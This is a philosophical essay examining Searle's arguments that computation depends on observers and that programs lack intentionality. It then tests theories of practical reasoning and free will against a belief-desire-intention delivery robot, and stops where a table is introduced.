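Searle uses Marr's terms to describe a stone falling from a cliff, which covers a distance of s = ½gt² in time t. The stone's task is to reach the ground in a certain time, an algorithm matches distance to time, and rock and air implement the algorithm. Nobody believes that the stone follows an algorithm, and the usual explanation is that the function describes the stone, whereas a brain carries out its computations on representations. Searle accepts the distinction but asks what fact about a pattern of light on the retina makes it information, and what fixes its content. He says he could find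 no satisfactory answer in the literature.

The eye reflex is a harder case. If you turn your head to the right at 20 degrees per second, your eyes turn left at the same speed and keep the image steady. Searle thinks we are following no rule when this happens, although it looks as if we are unconsciously following the rule "move the eyes equally and oppositely to the head". He thinks the reflex looks purposeful for the same reason the shape of a fish does. The eyes move as they do because of how the nervous system is built, and animals with steadier images were more likely to survive.

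The philosopher Martin Davies, whom Searle quotes, replied that the reflex involves tacit knowledge of the rule. For a system to have such knowledge, Davies said, it must convert representations of head speed into representations of eye speed, and all the movements that conform to the rule must have the same causal explanation. So a device with a separate spring for each head speed would conform to the rule without tacitly knowing it, but a device with one mechanism for all speeds might tacitly know it.

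This second condition identifies a real difference between devices that behave alike, which Searle's contrast between following a rule and fitting it does not capture. But gravity is also a single explanation for every fall, so the stone meets the condition as well as the reflex does. Only the first condition could then separate them, and Searle asks what makes the activity of these cells represent speed rather than just vary with it. In the passage he quotes, Davies takes it for granted that the cells represent speed.

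### Thirst, sentences and lawns

Searle's question assumes a distinction between features that depend on observers and features that don't. The object in his pocket would have its mass even if there were no people, but it is a Swiss Army knife only because people designed it and use it as one. Observer-dependent features need not be arbitrary, since not just anything will serve as a knife. They can also appear in causal explanations. A rise in American interest rates, for example, pushes up the dollar through the attitudes of investors. Those investors are part of the economy that the economist is explaining, whereas a scientist who interprets someone else's neurons is not part of that person's brain.

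Searle applies the distinction to intentionality and gets three cases. A thirsty man's desire for water has *intrinsic* intentionality, because it is about water whatever anyone else thinks. The sentence "I am thirsty" has real but *derived* intentionality, because its meaning depends on people speaking English. A "thirsty" lawn has no real intentionality, only *as-if* intentionality, because calling it thirsty just compares it to something that is. Searle's examples of intrinsic, derived and as-if information are, respectively, a woman who knows the way to San Jose, a book that gives directions, and tree rings from which an expert can infer the tree's age.

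On Searle's scheme, the figures on a calculator's display have derived intentionality, and saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen presumably ascribes only as-if intentionality to it. Nothing in either machine has intrinsic intentionality. Searle's dog Ludwig does have it, although his hunger needs no symbols.

Searle then argues that computation also depends on observers. A climber with a stopwatch can use the stone to measure the cliff. If it falls for 3 seconds, the cliff is about 44 metres high. The stone obeys the same law as before, but its fall is now part of a computation because someone is using it for one. Similarly, a farmer can add three and two by counting the cows in two fields, but the farmer does the adding. Searle thinks that a pocket calculator is like the cows, in that a person uses it to add but it does no adding itself.

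### Does a wall run a word processor?

Searle had defended this claim at greater length seven years earlier, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990). He argued that a computer can be made of anything whose states we can treat as zeros and ones. A carburettor, by contrast, has to have a particular physical effect, so it can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons. Ned Block had described logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese. Searle concluded that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the structure of the program.

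In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers replied by defining what it takes to run a program. On his definition, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This requires that physical states can be matched to formal states so that, whenever the formal rules lead from one state to another, the physical state matching the first reliably causes the physical state matching the second.

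A lamp with a push button is a simple example. It has two states, on and off, and there are two possible inputs at each moment, a press or no press. Its rules are

(on, press) → off  (on, no press) → on
(off, press) → on  (off, no press) → off

Suppose a wall passes through four slightly different arrangements of molecules in four seconds. Someone could afterwards label these "on", "off", "on" and "off", and say that the wall has behaved like a lamp whose button was pressed every second. But the labels only fit what happened, and don't make it true that the wall would have stayed "on" if nobody had pressed anything. The lamp would have stayed on, because it satisfies all four rules, including those for when the button isn't pressed.

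The requirements grow quickly with the size of the program. A computation whose state has 1,000 parts with ten possible values each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the definition requires each to lead to the right next state. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet this requirement at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). He accepts that every object implements some trivial computation, such as one with a single state, but denies that the wall is running WordStar.

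Not everyone accepts that what a system would have done in other circumstances matters. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than the one about the wall. He argues that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same trace as a given automaton running a program. This would be important if a machine's mental life during that period depended only on what happened in it. It matters less for whether the machine is running the program, because most of what programmers mean by running a program concerns what the machine would do with other inputs.

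Searle had conceded that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because a physical state counts as computational only when someone assigns it a computational role. But Chalmers requires only that a suitable matching exist, whether or not anyone has made it, just as a key can fit a lock that nobody has tried it in.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, tries to save what is right in Searle's point. Preston thinks "observer-relative" is a bad name for it, since a computer doesn't stop computing when nobody is watching or when someone changes their mind about it. But at some stage engineers decided that a high voltage would count as 1 and a low one as 0, and they could have chosen the reverse. So a laptop is a computer in the way that a banknote is money. This is a fact, but it depends on what certain people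 once did, and nothing in physics or biology depends on a choice of this kind.

*Why we view the brain as a computer* (Shagrir, 2006) uses an imaginary nerve cell to show how much can depend on such choices. The cell has two inputs, one for brown things and one for cows. It gives a strong output (over 50 millivolts) if both inputs are strong, a weak one (under 25) if both are weak, and a middling one otherwise. If only strong signals count as 1, the cell is an AND gate, which gives a 1 when both inputs are 1. If middling signals also count as 1, the same cell is an OR gate, which needs only one input to be 1. Both descriptions are true at once. Shagrir says that the cell computes AND when it acts as a detector of brown cows, so what the signals represent helps determine which computation it performs.

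Searle is right that the physics alone may not single out one computation as *the* computation a device performs, but there is still a fact about which structures the device has. The cell implements AND and OR, and there are countless functions it doesn't implement. Chalmers can accept this, since he says that the machine on his desk runs many computations at once. But Shagrir argues in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that if having a mind only requires implementing the right automaton, and one system can implement several automata, then one system might have several minds, which is harder for Chalmers to accept.

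Shagrir's earlier paper also suggests why scientists describe brains, but not stomachs, as computers. To reach for a cup, you need to know its direction relative to your head. If it is 10 degrees to the right of where you are looking and your eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left, then it is 10 degrees to the left of straight ahead. In a region of the monkey's brain, researchers found cells that responded to eye position, others that responded to where a target fell on the retina, and a larger group that combined the two. David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained an artificial network to work out the direction from those two kinds of input, and its middle layer came to behave much like the cells that combined them. The mathematics of the network corresponds to the geometry of eyes and targets, and Shagrir thinks this is why the mathematics explains how the brain gets from one piece of information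 to another. Nobody tries to explain digestion this way, because digestion doesn't involve getting from one piece of information to another.

Shagrir agrees with Searle that calling the brain a computer is partly a matter of perspective. But once we adopt that perspective, we have to discover what the cells represent and what operations they perform. This reply to Searle works better for brains than for machines, since Shagrir also says that the symbols in a desktop computer indisputably get their content from us. Even for brains, Shagrir allows that neuroscientists' talk of "representing" may refer to little more than which stimuli cause which cells to fire, and Searle would call that as-if information.

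### The agent inside

Searle thinks that if the computation in Ludwig's brain doesn't depend on any observer, someone in there must be doing it, as a person does long division. But a person doing long division has mastered the method and intends to carry it out. If Ludwig's ability to catch a ball depends on an inner agent who intends to calculate a parabola, we have explained one intelligent performance by another. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man". Searle finds the fallacy in Marr's theory of vision, which ends with a description of the scene, and asks who reads that description.

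Dennett's answer was to divide an agent's work among ever simpler sub-agents until a machine can do it. In Searle's example, a computer multiplies 6 by 8 by adding 6 to itself seven times. It adds by converting the numbers to binary and following steps such as "print a zero, erase a one". The agent at the top knows how to multiply, the one below only how to add, and those at the bottom can only say "zero one". Searle objects that someone still has to interpret the voltages at the bottom as zeros and ones.

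Dennett's method explains how a system can do clever work when none of its parts is clever. Nothing has to read the voltage in a logic gate, because the voltage opens or closes the gate by itself. Hobbs answers Searle similarly: "There are no little men in our machines." Searle is right that this doesn't explain what makes a voltage a zero, but by Chalmers's definition, a voltage is a zero if it has the right place in a pattern of causes. Together, the two replies describe something that the fourth step of Searle's argument leaves out, a computation that exists whether or not anyone interprets it and that no agent carries out. The dilemma fails unless Searle can show that a pattern of causes isn't enough for computation, and he mostly asserts this.

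### What lies between intentions and neurons

If the argument had worked, explanations of cognition would come in only two kinds. We could explain how a woman starts her car by saying that she turns the key, and how she turns the key by saying that she grips it and rotates her wrist. Eventually we would reach something that she just does, which Searle calls a basic action. He says there is also basic cognition, such as seeing the computer on one's desk. Below that point there would be only neurons, muscles and chemistry. Searle's dog, Ludwig, jumps to where he thinks his mouth and the ball will meet, and a biologist could explain the rest. Computational models of the brain might still be useful, but only in the way that models of the stomach are, and they would not identify a further level of causes.

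Searle supports this with an argument about logic. Someone believes that Clinton will win the election if he carries California, learns that he will carry it, and concludes that he will win. A cognitive scientist might add that she unconsciously applied a rule for "if" sentences, but Searle replies that she simply saw that the conclusion followed. He cites a paradox of Lewis Carroll's. If she needed a rule to get from her premises to the conclusion, she would need another rule to apply the first one, and so on without end. This is a good objection to the view that she consults the rule, but it doesn't refute a theory on which her brain is built to make the transition. Searle's reply also doesn't explain why people find some valid inferences so much harder than others.

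Searle also says that although a word processor simulates a typewriter very well, nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing software. He is right that similar behaviour does not establish a shared algorithm. But researchers have other evidence, such as the experiments that led Marr and Poggio to replace their first matching algorithm. It is hard to see how experiments could count against an algorithm if there were no fact about which algorithm the brain uses.

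Hobbs complains that Searle repeats but never justifies his claim that an unconscious brain contains nothing except neurophysiology. In a computer, Hobbs says, the rules really are in the data structures, and the procedures that use them really do follow them. They have causal powers because matter implements them, as do conscious intentions. Hobbs doesn't claim that the brain has such a level of rules, since research may yet show that we don't need one. But that would be a discovery about brains, and Searle meant his argument to settle the matter before any such research.

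According to Rapaport, Searle accepts that a rise in temperature in a car engine's cylinder causes an explosion, although both consist of events among molecules. This makes his position on computers harder to defend, because if heat can be a cause at its own level, the arrangement of a circuit could be one too.

Rapaport thinks that Searle has missed a level, and explains it with an example from the theatre. We can distinguish the character Hamlet, the actor Laurence Olivier, and Olivier playing Hamlet. In the same way, we can distinguish an abstract description of mental processes, the brain, and mental processes as the brain implements them. Other actors can play Hamlet, so perhaps a computer can implement the same processes. The comparison is a good one, but an actor playing Hamlet really speaks Hamlet's lines and does not really die. Rapaport still has to show that believing is like speaking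 in this respect, so that a machine that implements a process of belief really believes something.

### The Chinese room

So a computer may really compute, independently of any observer, without anything in it being about anything. To show that this is actually the case, Searle has to rely on his older and more famous argument from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). That paper responded to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it.

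Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English for matching one set of shapes with another. People pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes Chinese back. He doesn't know that the writing consists of stories, questions about them and his answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, but he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because programs deal only with the shapes of symbols (syntax) and understanding requires knowing what they mean (semantics).

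The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. He answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a story was about hamburgers. Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and legs. Searle answers that even if some of the Chinese symbols came from the camera and others moved the legs, he would still only be matching shapes.

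Chalmers objects that Searle's argument confuses a program with a machine that runs it. The program is syntax, but the running machine is a physical object in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. He also asks us to imagine replacing a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one with tiny demons that play the same causal role, then merging the demons until a single one does all the work using slips of paper. It doesn't seem plausible that the speaker's mind disappears at any step. The final demon understands no Chinese, but we had no reason to expect it to, because the understanding belongs to the system it keeps running.

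This is a good answer to the memorising man, because his failure to understand does not settle what a system running in his head understands. But it depends on Chalmers's claim that a mind is an "organisational invariant", meaning that it survives any change that preserves the pattern of causes among the parts. Digestion is not one, because a computer model of a stomach digests nothing, whatever its pattern of causes. Chalmers argues that belief and learning are different from digestion because we define them by their causal roles. He adds that part of a belief's content may depend on its surroundings. Searle denies that causal role is enough. Harnad (2012) also denies it in *The causal topography of cognition*, where he holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

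Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies only to a machine that copies the causal organisation of a brain in fine detail. A program that produces the same answers in a quite different way might lack the organisation that matters, and Chalmers accepts that Block's look-up machine may have no mind.

Rapaport argues that syntax can be enough for semantics. On his view, we know what "hamburger" means because the word is linked to other words and to internal records of what we have seen and tasted. These links among internal symbols are syntactic, and a computer can have them too. Searle would say that the man in the room could follow such links and still not know what a hamburger is. But the man's ignorance is relevant only if he is the one who ought to understand, and defenders of the systems reply deny that he is. The two sides have disagreed about this for decades. The Chinese room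 illustrates that good answers don't guarantee understanding, but it gives no independent way to find out whether the whole system understands.

Searle accepted that machines can think. He said that we are such machines, and that a machine made of other materials might have intentionality if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He also agreed that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we found out that a formal program produced the behaviour. He and Dennett therefore disagree less about what counts as evidence of a mind than about what would defeat that evidence.

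### Whether our own intentionality is derived

Dennett went further and denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagined someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the sleeper's capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that its designer could not foresee. By Searle's standard, its goals are derived however clever it becomes, because it exists to serve the sleeper. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are derived, then ours are too, because biologists describe us as machines that natural selection built to preserve our genes.

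Searle's remarks about the fish contain the reply that evolution has no intentionality for us to derive ours from, because natural selection has no purposes and fish with a certain shape simply survive better. This seems right, since a map gets its meaning from people who understand maps, and nothing stood in that relation to our ancestors. But then the intentionality that Searle calls intrinsic arose in creatures shaped by a process that understood nothing. He needs to explain why a machine could not come to have it in a similar way, particularly one whose states were shaped by training and not assigned by an engineer. He can't answer that people built the machine for their own ends, because a child whose parents had her to help on the farm still has beliefs of her own. His answer is that brains have the right causal powers and programs alone do not, and he leaves it to future scientists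 to find out what those powers are.

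## What human practical reasoning requires, and whether a program can meet it

Philosophers of action have proposed conditions that someone must meet to act for a reason. These conditions are more specific than Searle's "right causal powers", and most of them do not mention what the agent is made of, so we can check a program against them one at a time.

### Reasons that justify and cause

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson defended the view that a woman takes her umbrella because of a belief and a desire together. He allowed any "pro-attitude", such as a value or a sense of duty, to take the place of the desire. The pair justifies her action by showing what seemed good about it to her. More controversially, Davidson claimed that the pair also causes her action.

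Davidson argued from the word "because" that a person's reason for acting is a cause of the action. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt. He is fond of her and would also like to inherit her house. Either reason would justify the visit, so if he went because he was fond of her and not because of the house, something other than justification must make that true. Davidson's answer was that only the fondness caused him to go.

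But an agent's beliefs and desires have to cause the act "in the right way". Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, adapts a case from one of Davidson's later essays. Smith boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith's belief and desire cause him to board, and he gets where he wanted to go, but only by accident. Davidson came to doubt that anyone could spell out what the right way is.

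Engineers can test part of this condition by changing only the destination stored in a robot and seeing whether it goes somewhere else. They can also recognise cases where the stored destination causes the robot's arrival in the wrong way. Suppose the robot's processor overheats while planning a route to room 12, the brakes fail, and the robot rolls down a ramp into room 12. The stored destination helped to cause its arrival, but the robot did not drive there on purpose. These tests don't settle whether the stored destination is a pro-attitude or just a number that steers the wheels.

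### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense of a request for a reason. In her best-known example, a man is pumping water into the tank of a house, and someone has poisoned the water. He is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the tank. If he knows about the poison, he may be filling the tank to kill the people inside. If he doesn't know, he will reject the question of why he is poisoning them, because he was not aware that he was. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts that the question applies.

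Anscombe also illustrated the difference between intending something and believing it. If a shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, he can't fix the mistake by crossing out "butter". But if a detective following him wrote down "butter", the detective should correct his notes.

A program can answer a series of "Why?" questions. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated toy blocks in response to typed English. When a user asked why it had made a move, it named the goal that the move served. If the user kept asking why, it named the goal behind each previous one, until it answered that the user had asked it to. SHRDLU drew these answers from the same record of goals that had directed its moves, whereas the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its behavior. But SHRDLU could not explain why it should do what users asked.

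### Intentions that settle a question

Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a suitable belief and desire. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this view leaves out what an intention does between the decision and the act. Suppose a teacher decides on Monday to take the nine o'clock train to Leeds on Friday. She stops weighing whether to go, and won't reopen the question without a good reason. She has to work out how to get to the station. When her dentist offers an appointment at half past nine on Friday, she turns it down. A mere desire to go to Leeds would not have these effects. She can want both the train and the appointment without being irrational, but she can't rationally intend both once she sees that they clash.

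Bratman thought that people need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. Intentions also settle ties. Newell's principle of rationality does not determine which of two equally good umbrellas to take, but a person can pick one and plan around it. On this account, a state is an intention largely because of how it affects later reasoning, and programmers have found that effect relatively easy to copy.

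### A standard the agent can fail

The shopper with the margarine has fallen short of his own intention. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley holds that an agent can have reasons only if it can make such mistakes. There must be a difference between pursuing one goal badly and pursuing another goal well. Hurley thinks a thermostat fails this test. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room settles at 17. We could say the thermostat is bad at reaching 20 or good at reaching 17, and nothing in the way it responds to temperature decides between these descriptions. The householder who set the dial can say it has gone wrong, but she is judging it by her own standard.

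In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) considers a stricter condition, the capacity to recognise reasons as reasons. A cat stalking a pigeon sees a large dog, feels afraid and retreats. A child reaching for an apple sees her friend frown, thinks it would be wrong to take the apple because it belongs to the friend, and decides to leave it. Both change course sensibly, but only the child thinks she would be open to criticism if she didn't. O'Brien suggests that the condition marks out one kind of intentional agent, and that the cat could still be an agent without meeting it.

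### Searle's gap

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle attacked what he called the Classical Model of rationality, which assumes that beliefs and desires cause rational actions. He objected that they are not enough. In *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will* (2010), he describes a "gap" in our experience of acting, which opens in three places. A voter's reasons for choosing a candidate do not seem to force her decision. After deciding, she still has to go and vote. Someone who has started to learn French has to keep making the effort. The gap between deciding and acting makes weakness of will possible.

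Searle argues that we cannot deliberate without assuming the gap is real. A diner offered pork or veal can't tell the waiter that he is a determinist and will just wait and see what he orders. Even refusing to choose would be something he chose to do. Searle admits this does not prove we have free will, since the assumption may be false even if we can't avoid making it.

In his 2001 book, which *Searle's Rationality in Action* (2014) quotes at length, Searle considered two hypotheses about whether the gap also exists in the brain. On the first, there is a gap in the psychology but none in the neurobiology. Someone choosing between Burgundy and Bordeaux feels she could order either, but the state of her brain already settles which she will order. Searle disliked this hypothesis because it makes the experience of freedom an illusion. He also thought it would make conscious decision-making useless,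 and that it would be strange for evolution to have produced something that uses so many biological resources but makes no difference to survival.

On the second hypothesis, the brain has no sufficient causes for the decision either. Consciousness is a feature of the whole system, as liquidity is of water, and the whole system moves towards a decision that earlier events have not fixed. Searle found this no more attractive than the first hypothesis. The only indeterminism physicists have established is quantum randomness, and a random choice is not a free one. In 2010 he suggested that consciousness might inherit the indeterminism of quantum mechanics without its randomness, since a whole need not share the features of its parts. But he called this extremely unlikely, and complained that it replaced one mystery with three: free will, consciousness and quantum mechanics.

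Searle's argument against the first hypothesis is weaker than it looks. He says that a conscious decision and the corresponding brain activity are the same process at different levels of description. If so, deliberation can make a difference even when earlier events determine its result. For example, a chess program's search is fully determined, but the program would make worse moves without it.

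Reviewers also doubted Searle's inference from the experience of a gap to a claim about causes. Metapsychology's review of *Rationality in Action* objects that feeling a gap is too little reason to think that beliefs and desires never suffice for an action. The 2014 post suggests that the brain activity that bridges the gap may be hidden from introspection, as infrared light is hidden from the eye. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that someone may carry an umbrella because he takes the coming rain to be a sufficient reason and cause, and that children can act for reasons without any view about sufficient causes. Mele's review of Searle's later book *Freedom and Neurobiology* points out that Searle excludes compatibilism, the view that free will is consistent with determinism, by definition rather than by argument.

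Programmers can easily make a program's choices undetermined, but this would not satisfy Searle. O'Brien imagines a computer in which, under certain conditions, a goal supplied by the designer has an 80 per cent chance of being suppressed and a 20 per cent chance of guiding the computer's behaviour. The designer no longer determines the outcome, but it isn't clear that the computer controls it either. Searle adds that only a conscious agent can have free will. On his view an ordinary program therefore lacks free will, though he doesn't claim to know that people have it.

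### A program that forms intentions

Bratman's theory had a direct influence on computer science. In 1988 he, David Israel and Martha Pollack used it to design an artificial agent with limited time to reason. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture along similar lines. A BDI program keeps records of what the world is like (its beliefs), the outcomes it is to bring about (its desires) and the courses of action it has committed itself to (its intentions). In 1995 Rao and Georgeff summarised how it works in a loop, which the program repeats for as long as it runs:

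1. Read the queue of new events and list the options they make available.
2. Deliberate, and select some of those options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. Carry out an action that the intentions call for.
5. Collect new events from outside.
6. Drop any goals and intentions that have been achieved.
7. Drop any that now appear impossible.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office receives an order at 9.50 to take a parcel to room 12 by 10.00. It can go by the east corridor in three minutes or the west corridor in five. It lists both routes, selects the east corridor because it is quicker, records the intention to deliver the parcel that way, and sets off. At 9.51 its sensors detect a cleaning trolley across the corridor. At step 6 the robot drops no plan or intention, because it has not yet delivered the parcel. At step 7 it drops the plan of going east, because it now has a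 record that the corridor is blocked, but it keeps the intention to deliver the parcel.

On the next pass through the loop, the robot can either wait for the trolley to move or turn round and take the west corridor. It chooses the west corridor. It needs a minute to get back to where it started, so it should arrive at 9.57. On the way, it receives a request to collect some post, which would take six minutes. That would make the parcel three minutes late, so the robot puts off the request, much as the teacher turned down the dentist. At 9.57 it hands over the parcel, drops the intention to deliver it, and is free to collect the post.

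*DiPRA* (2009), which presents a program inspired by the 1988 design, calls deciding what to do "deliberation" and deciding how to do it "means-ends reasoning". The robot was replanning when it changed corridors. If it had given up on the parcel to fetch the post, it would have been reconsidering its intention. Designers have to decide how often a program should reconsider its intentions. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which rarely reconsidered, with "cautious" ones in a simulated world. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious ones when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's view that an agent with limited time benefits from treating some questions as settled.

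The robot meets Bratman's condition in a modest way. It still intends to deliver the parcel after a plan fails, and that intention leads it to look for another plan and rule out an option that would conflict with the delivery. A machine that only followed a fixed route would have stopped at the trolley or hit it.

### Naming a variable GOAL

But the words "belief" and "intention" in that account came from the programmers. In his 1976 article "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that a programmer who calls part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL may mislead other people, and above all himself, into thinking that the program understands something or has a goal. He advised calling it something like G0034 instead, and then seeing whether one could convince anyone that G0034 did part of the job of understanding. He thought the famous General Problem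 Solver of the 1950s would have caused much less excitement if its name had described what it did, which was to use local features to guide its search of a network.

If we follow his advice and replace every name in the delivery robot's program with a meaningless label, the robot will behave exactly as before. An engineer who had never seen the original program could still discover that one record, say G0034, stays the same while the robot's route changes, and that the robot tries different means until the world matches G0034 and then deletes it. She would have good grounds for calling G0034 a goal in the sense that Bratman's theory needs. But she would find no evidence that the parcel's arrival mattered to the robot.

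The word "belief" is harder to justify. In many such programs, the programmers decide in advance what each symbol stands for, so the record that the east corridor is blocked may be about a corridor only because they said so. *DiPRA* describes an attempt to reduce this dependence. Its program controls a simulated thief that looks for treasure in a 19-room house while avoiding guards. The thief's beliefs depend on how active its lower-level routines for perceiving and moving are, so they change as it interacts with the house. This connects its symbols to its surroundings in a way that doesn't depend on programmers assigning their meanings, although the programmers still designed the routines.

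Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems always ultimately pursue human goals, even when they set themselves smaller ones. In her example, a mental health monitoring app overestimates a user's risk of self-harm when it is unsure. The software alone cannot explain this caution, because the designers decided that the app should encourage people to seek help. Animals, by contrast, have goals such as survival that nobody gave them.

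Popa's main concern is who should take responsibility when such a system fails, and she argues that point convincingly. Her argument is weaker as a case that the system isn't acting for reasons, because people can act for reasons even when others gave them their goals. For O'Brien, an agent needs some independence from its desires, including the ability to hold them back, whether they come from a designer or from biology. The delivery robot can put off collecting the post only when that conflicts with another order, and it can't assess whether an order is worth carrying out.

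### Can a machine think "I shall"?

In "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981), the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no program could form an intention, however good its planning. As Berkich sets it out, her argument runs as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form an intention, one must endorse a thought such as "I shall do A", and this requires a first-person perspective.
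3. To have a first-person perspective, one must be conscious of one's thoughts as one's own.
4. A machine only transforms separate pieces of input according to rules.
5. Nothing that works in this way can be self-conscious.
6. So machines cannot act.

Baker supports the second step by arguing that no description can replace "I". Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer himself. Similarly, she says, someone can have any amount of third-person information without gaining first-person knowledge, and a programmer can give a machine only third-person information. If she is right, computers also can't lie, make promises or have wicked intentions, because these all involve intending something.

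Berkich accepts that nobody knows how to program self-consciousness, but he disputes the second step. Davidson's account of intention doesn't mention "I". It requires the agent to believe that by doing one thing it will bring about another, but Berkich thinks this belief need only be about the agent, which need not think of itself as "I". He imagines a caveman called Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree", he would probably be too slow to escape.

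Berkich also thinks that Baker's idea of a program is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car whose route depends on a notched disc, where whoever cuts the notches decides everything the car will do. But a machine with sensors acquires information that its programmer never had, and a machine that learns changes its own program. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground and chose between routes themselves. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort" and concedes that someone still has to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

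Baker's point about Oedipus applies to robots. Suppose a fleet's control centre broadcasts that unit 7 has a low battery. If nothing connected "unit 7" with its own charging routine, unit 7 could store that message and keep driving until it ran out of power. So a robot needs some information about itself that directly affects what it does, such as the marker for its own position on its map. Engineers routinely build such connections. These connections don't make a robot self-conscious, but they suggest that what Baker found missing from third-person information could partly be a matter of how a machine uses information rather than how much it has.

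Baker later allowed for something similar. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* (2013), she distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that infants and many animals share. A dog that wants its bone and digs where it remembers the bone is buried reasons from its own point of view, without any concept of itself. Once Baker accepts this as practical reasoning, her 1981 argument can exclude machines only from the kind of agency that needs a concept of oneself. Berkich points out that she didn't explain how children get from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one.

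### Reasons without concepts

Hurley had argued that animals like Baker's dog can have reasons of their own even if they lack concepts, meaning that they can't take a thought apart and use the pieces in any context. Her evidence includes experiments in which rats that had learned to press a lever for food pressed it less when pressing no longer brought food. But they kept approaching the place where food usually appeared, even when approaching it caused the experimenters to withhold the food. So the rats press the lever as a means of getting food, but they don't approach the place for that reason.

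Even lever pressing is less flexible than one might expect. If the rats come to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach the food less, but they press the lever as often as before until they encounter the sugar again. Hurley concludes that flexibility comes in degrees and that an animal may have "islands of practical rationality". For example, a monkey might infer that A outranks C from seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C, yet be unable to reason the same way about which trees have the most fruit. It would still have its own reasons for how it treated A.

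The monkey must also be able to make mistakes, and Hurley doesn't think complexity alone can explain how. A more complicated thermostat might just behave in more complicated ways. She thinks an animal's history helps determine what it is supposed to do, because its abilities evolved to serve certain functions. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but points out that having concepts doesn't solve the problem either. If a person reasons correctly about rank and wrongly about trees, we can still ask whether he has misapplied a rule that covers both or correctly applied one that covers only rank.

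Hurley was writing about animals, but her view gives two kinds of support to the claim that the delivery robot has reasons. First, the robot can't reason about anything except parcels and corridors, but that doesn't by itself mean that it has no reasons. Second, if something outside an animal can help determine what counts as a mistake for it, then the designers' role in setting the robot's standard isn't a decisive objection. The robot is still much less flexible than a rat, which can learn that it no longer wants something.

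### Could the robot have done otherwise?

Searle's gap seems to be the condition that an ordinary program most clearly cannot meet. But List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a deterministic program can have real alternatives. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative actions to choose from, and controls its actions because its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

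List's argument for alternatives depends on levels of description. Suppose a robot at a junction is in one of four exact physical states, and its program sends it left from states 1 and 2 and right from states 3 and 4. Given the exact state, only one turn is possible. But we might describe the robot as an agent, mentioning only that it is at the junction, is trying to reach room 12 and has no record of either corridor being blocked. This description could be true of all four states, so given the description alone, the robot may turn either way. List holds that this second kind of possibility matters for choice, rather than the first, because we explain choices by what an agent wants and believes.

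We can describe a falling pinball just as loosely, and it would also have several possible paths. List answers that a system has choices only if we explain it best as an agent that chooses. He therefore excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, because we can explain them equally well as devices that pass from one state to the next by a fixed rule. Searle would not accept this as free will. He asks whether the total state of the agent, including every neuron, leaves more than one action possible, and List's robot fails that test. List and Searle disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means, and no experiment on the robot would settle that disagreement.

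An experiment can test the third condition, control. An intention makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Engineers can test this far more cleanly on a robot than on a person. They can delete a delivery robot's intention to reach room 12 and see whether the robot stops, then restore the intention, vary the lighting or the starting point, and see whether the robot still goes there.

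The delivery robot is a borderline case for List. Its programmers can explain each turn from the code, but to say why it turned round at the trolley, they would probably mention where it was going. List adds that if a system is too complex to explain feasibly without referring to its goals, we have the same grounds for treating it as a choosing agent as we have with people. These grounds could disappear as researchers get better at explaining such systems in other ways. List can accept this because he regards the success of goal-based explanations as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks agency consists in that success. List also separates free will from consciousness and from moral responsibility, which requires understanding morality as well.

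The table shows what each condition would demand of a program.

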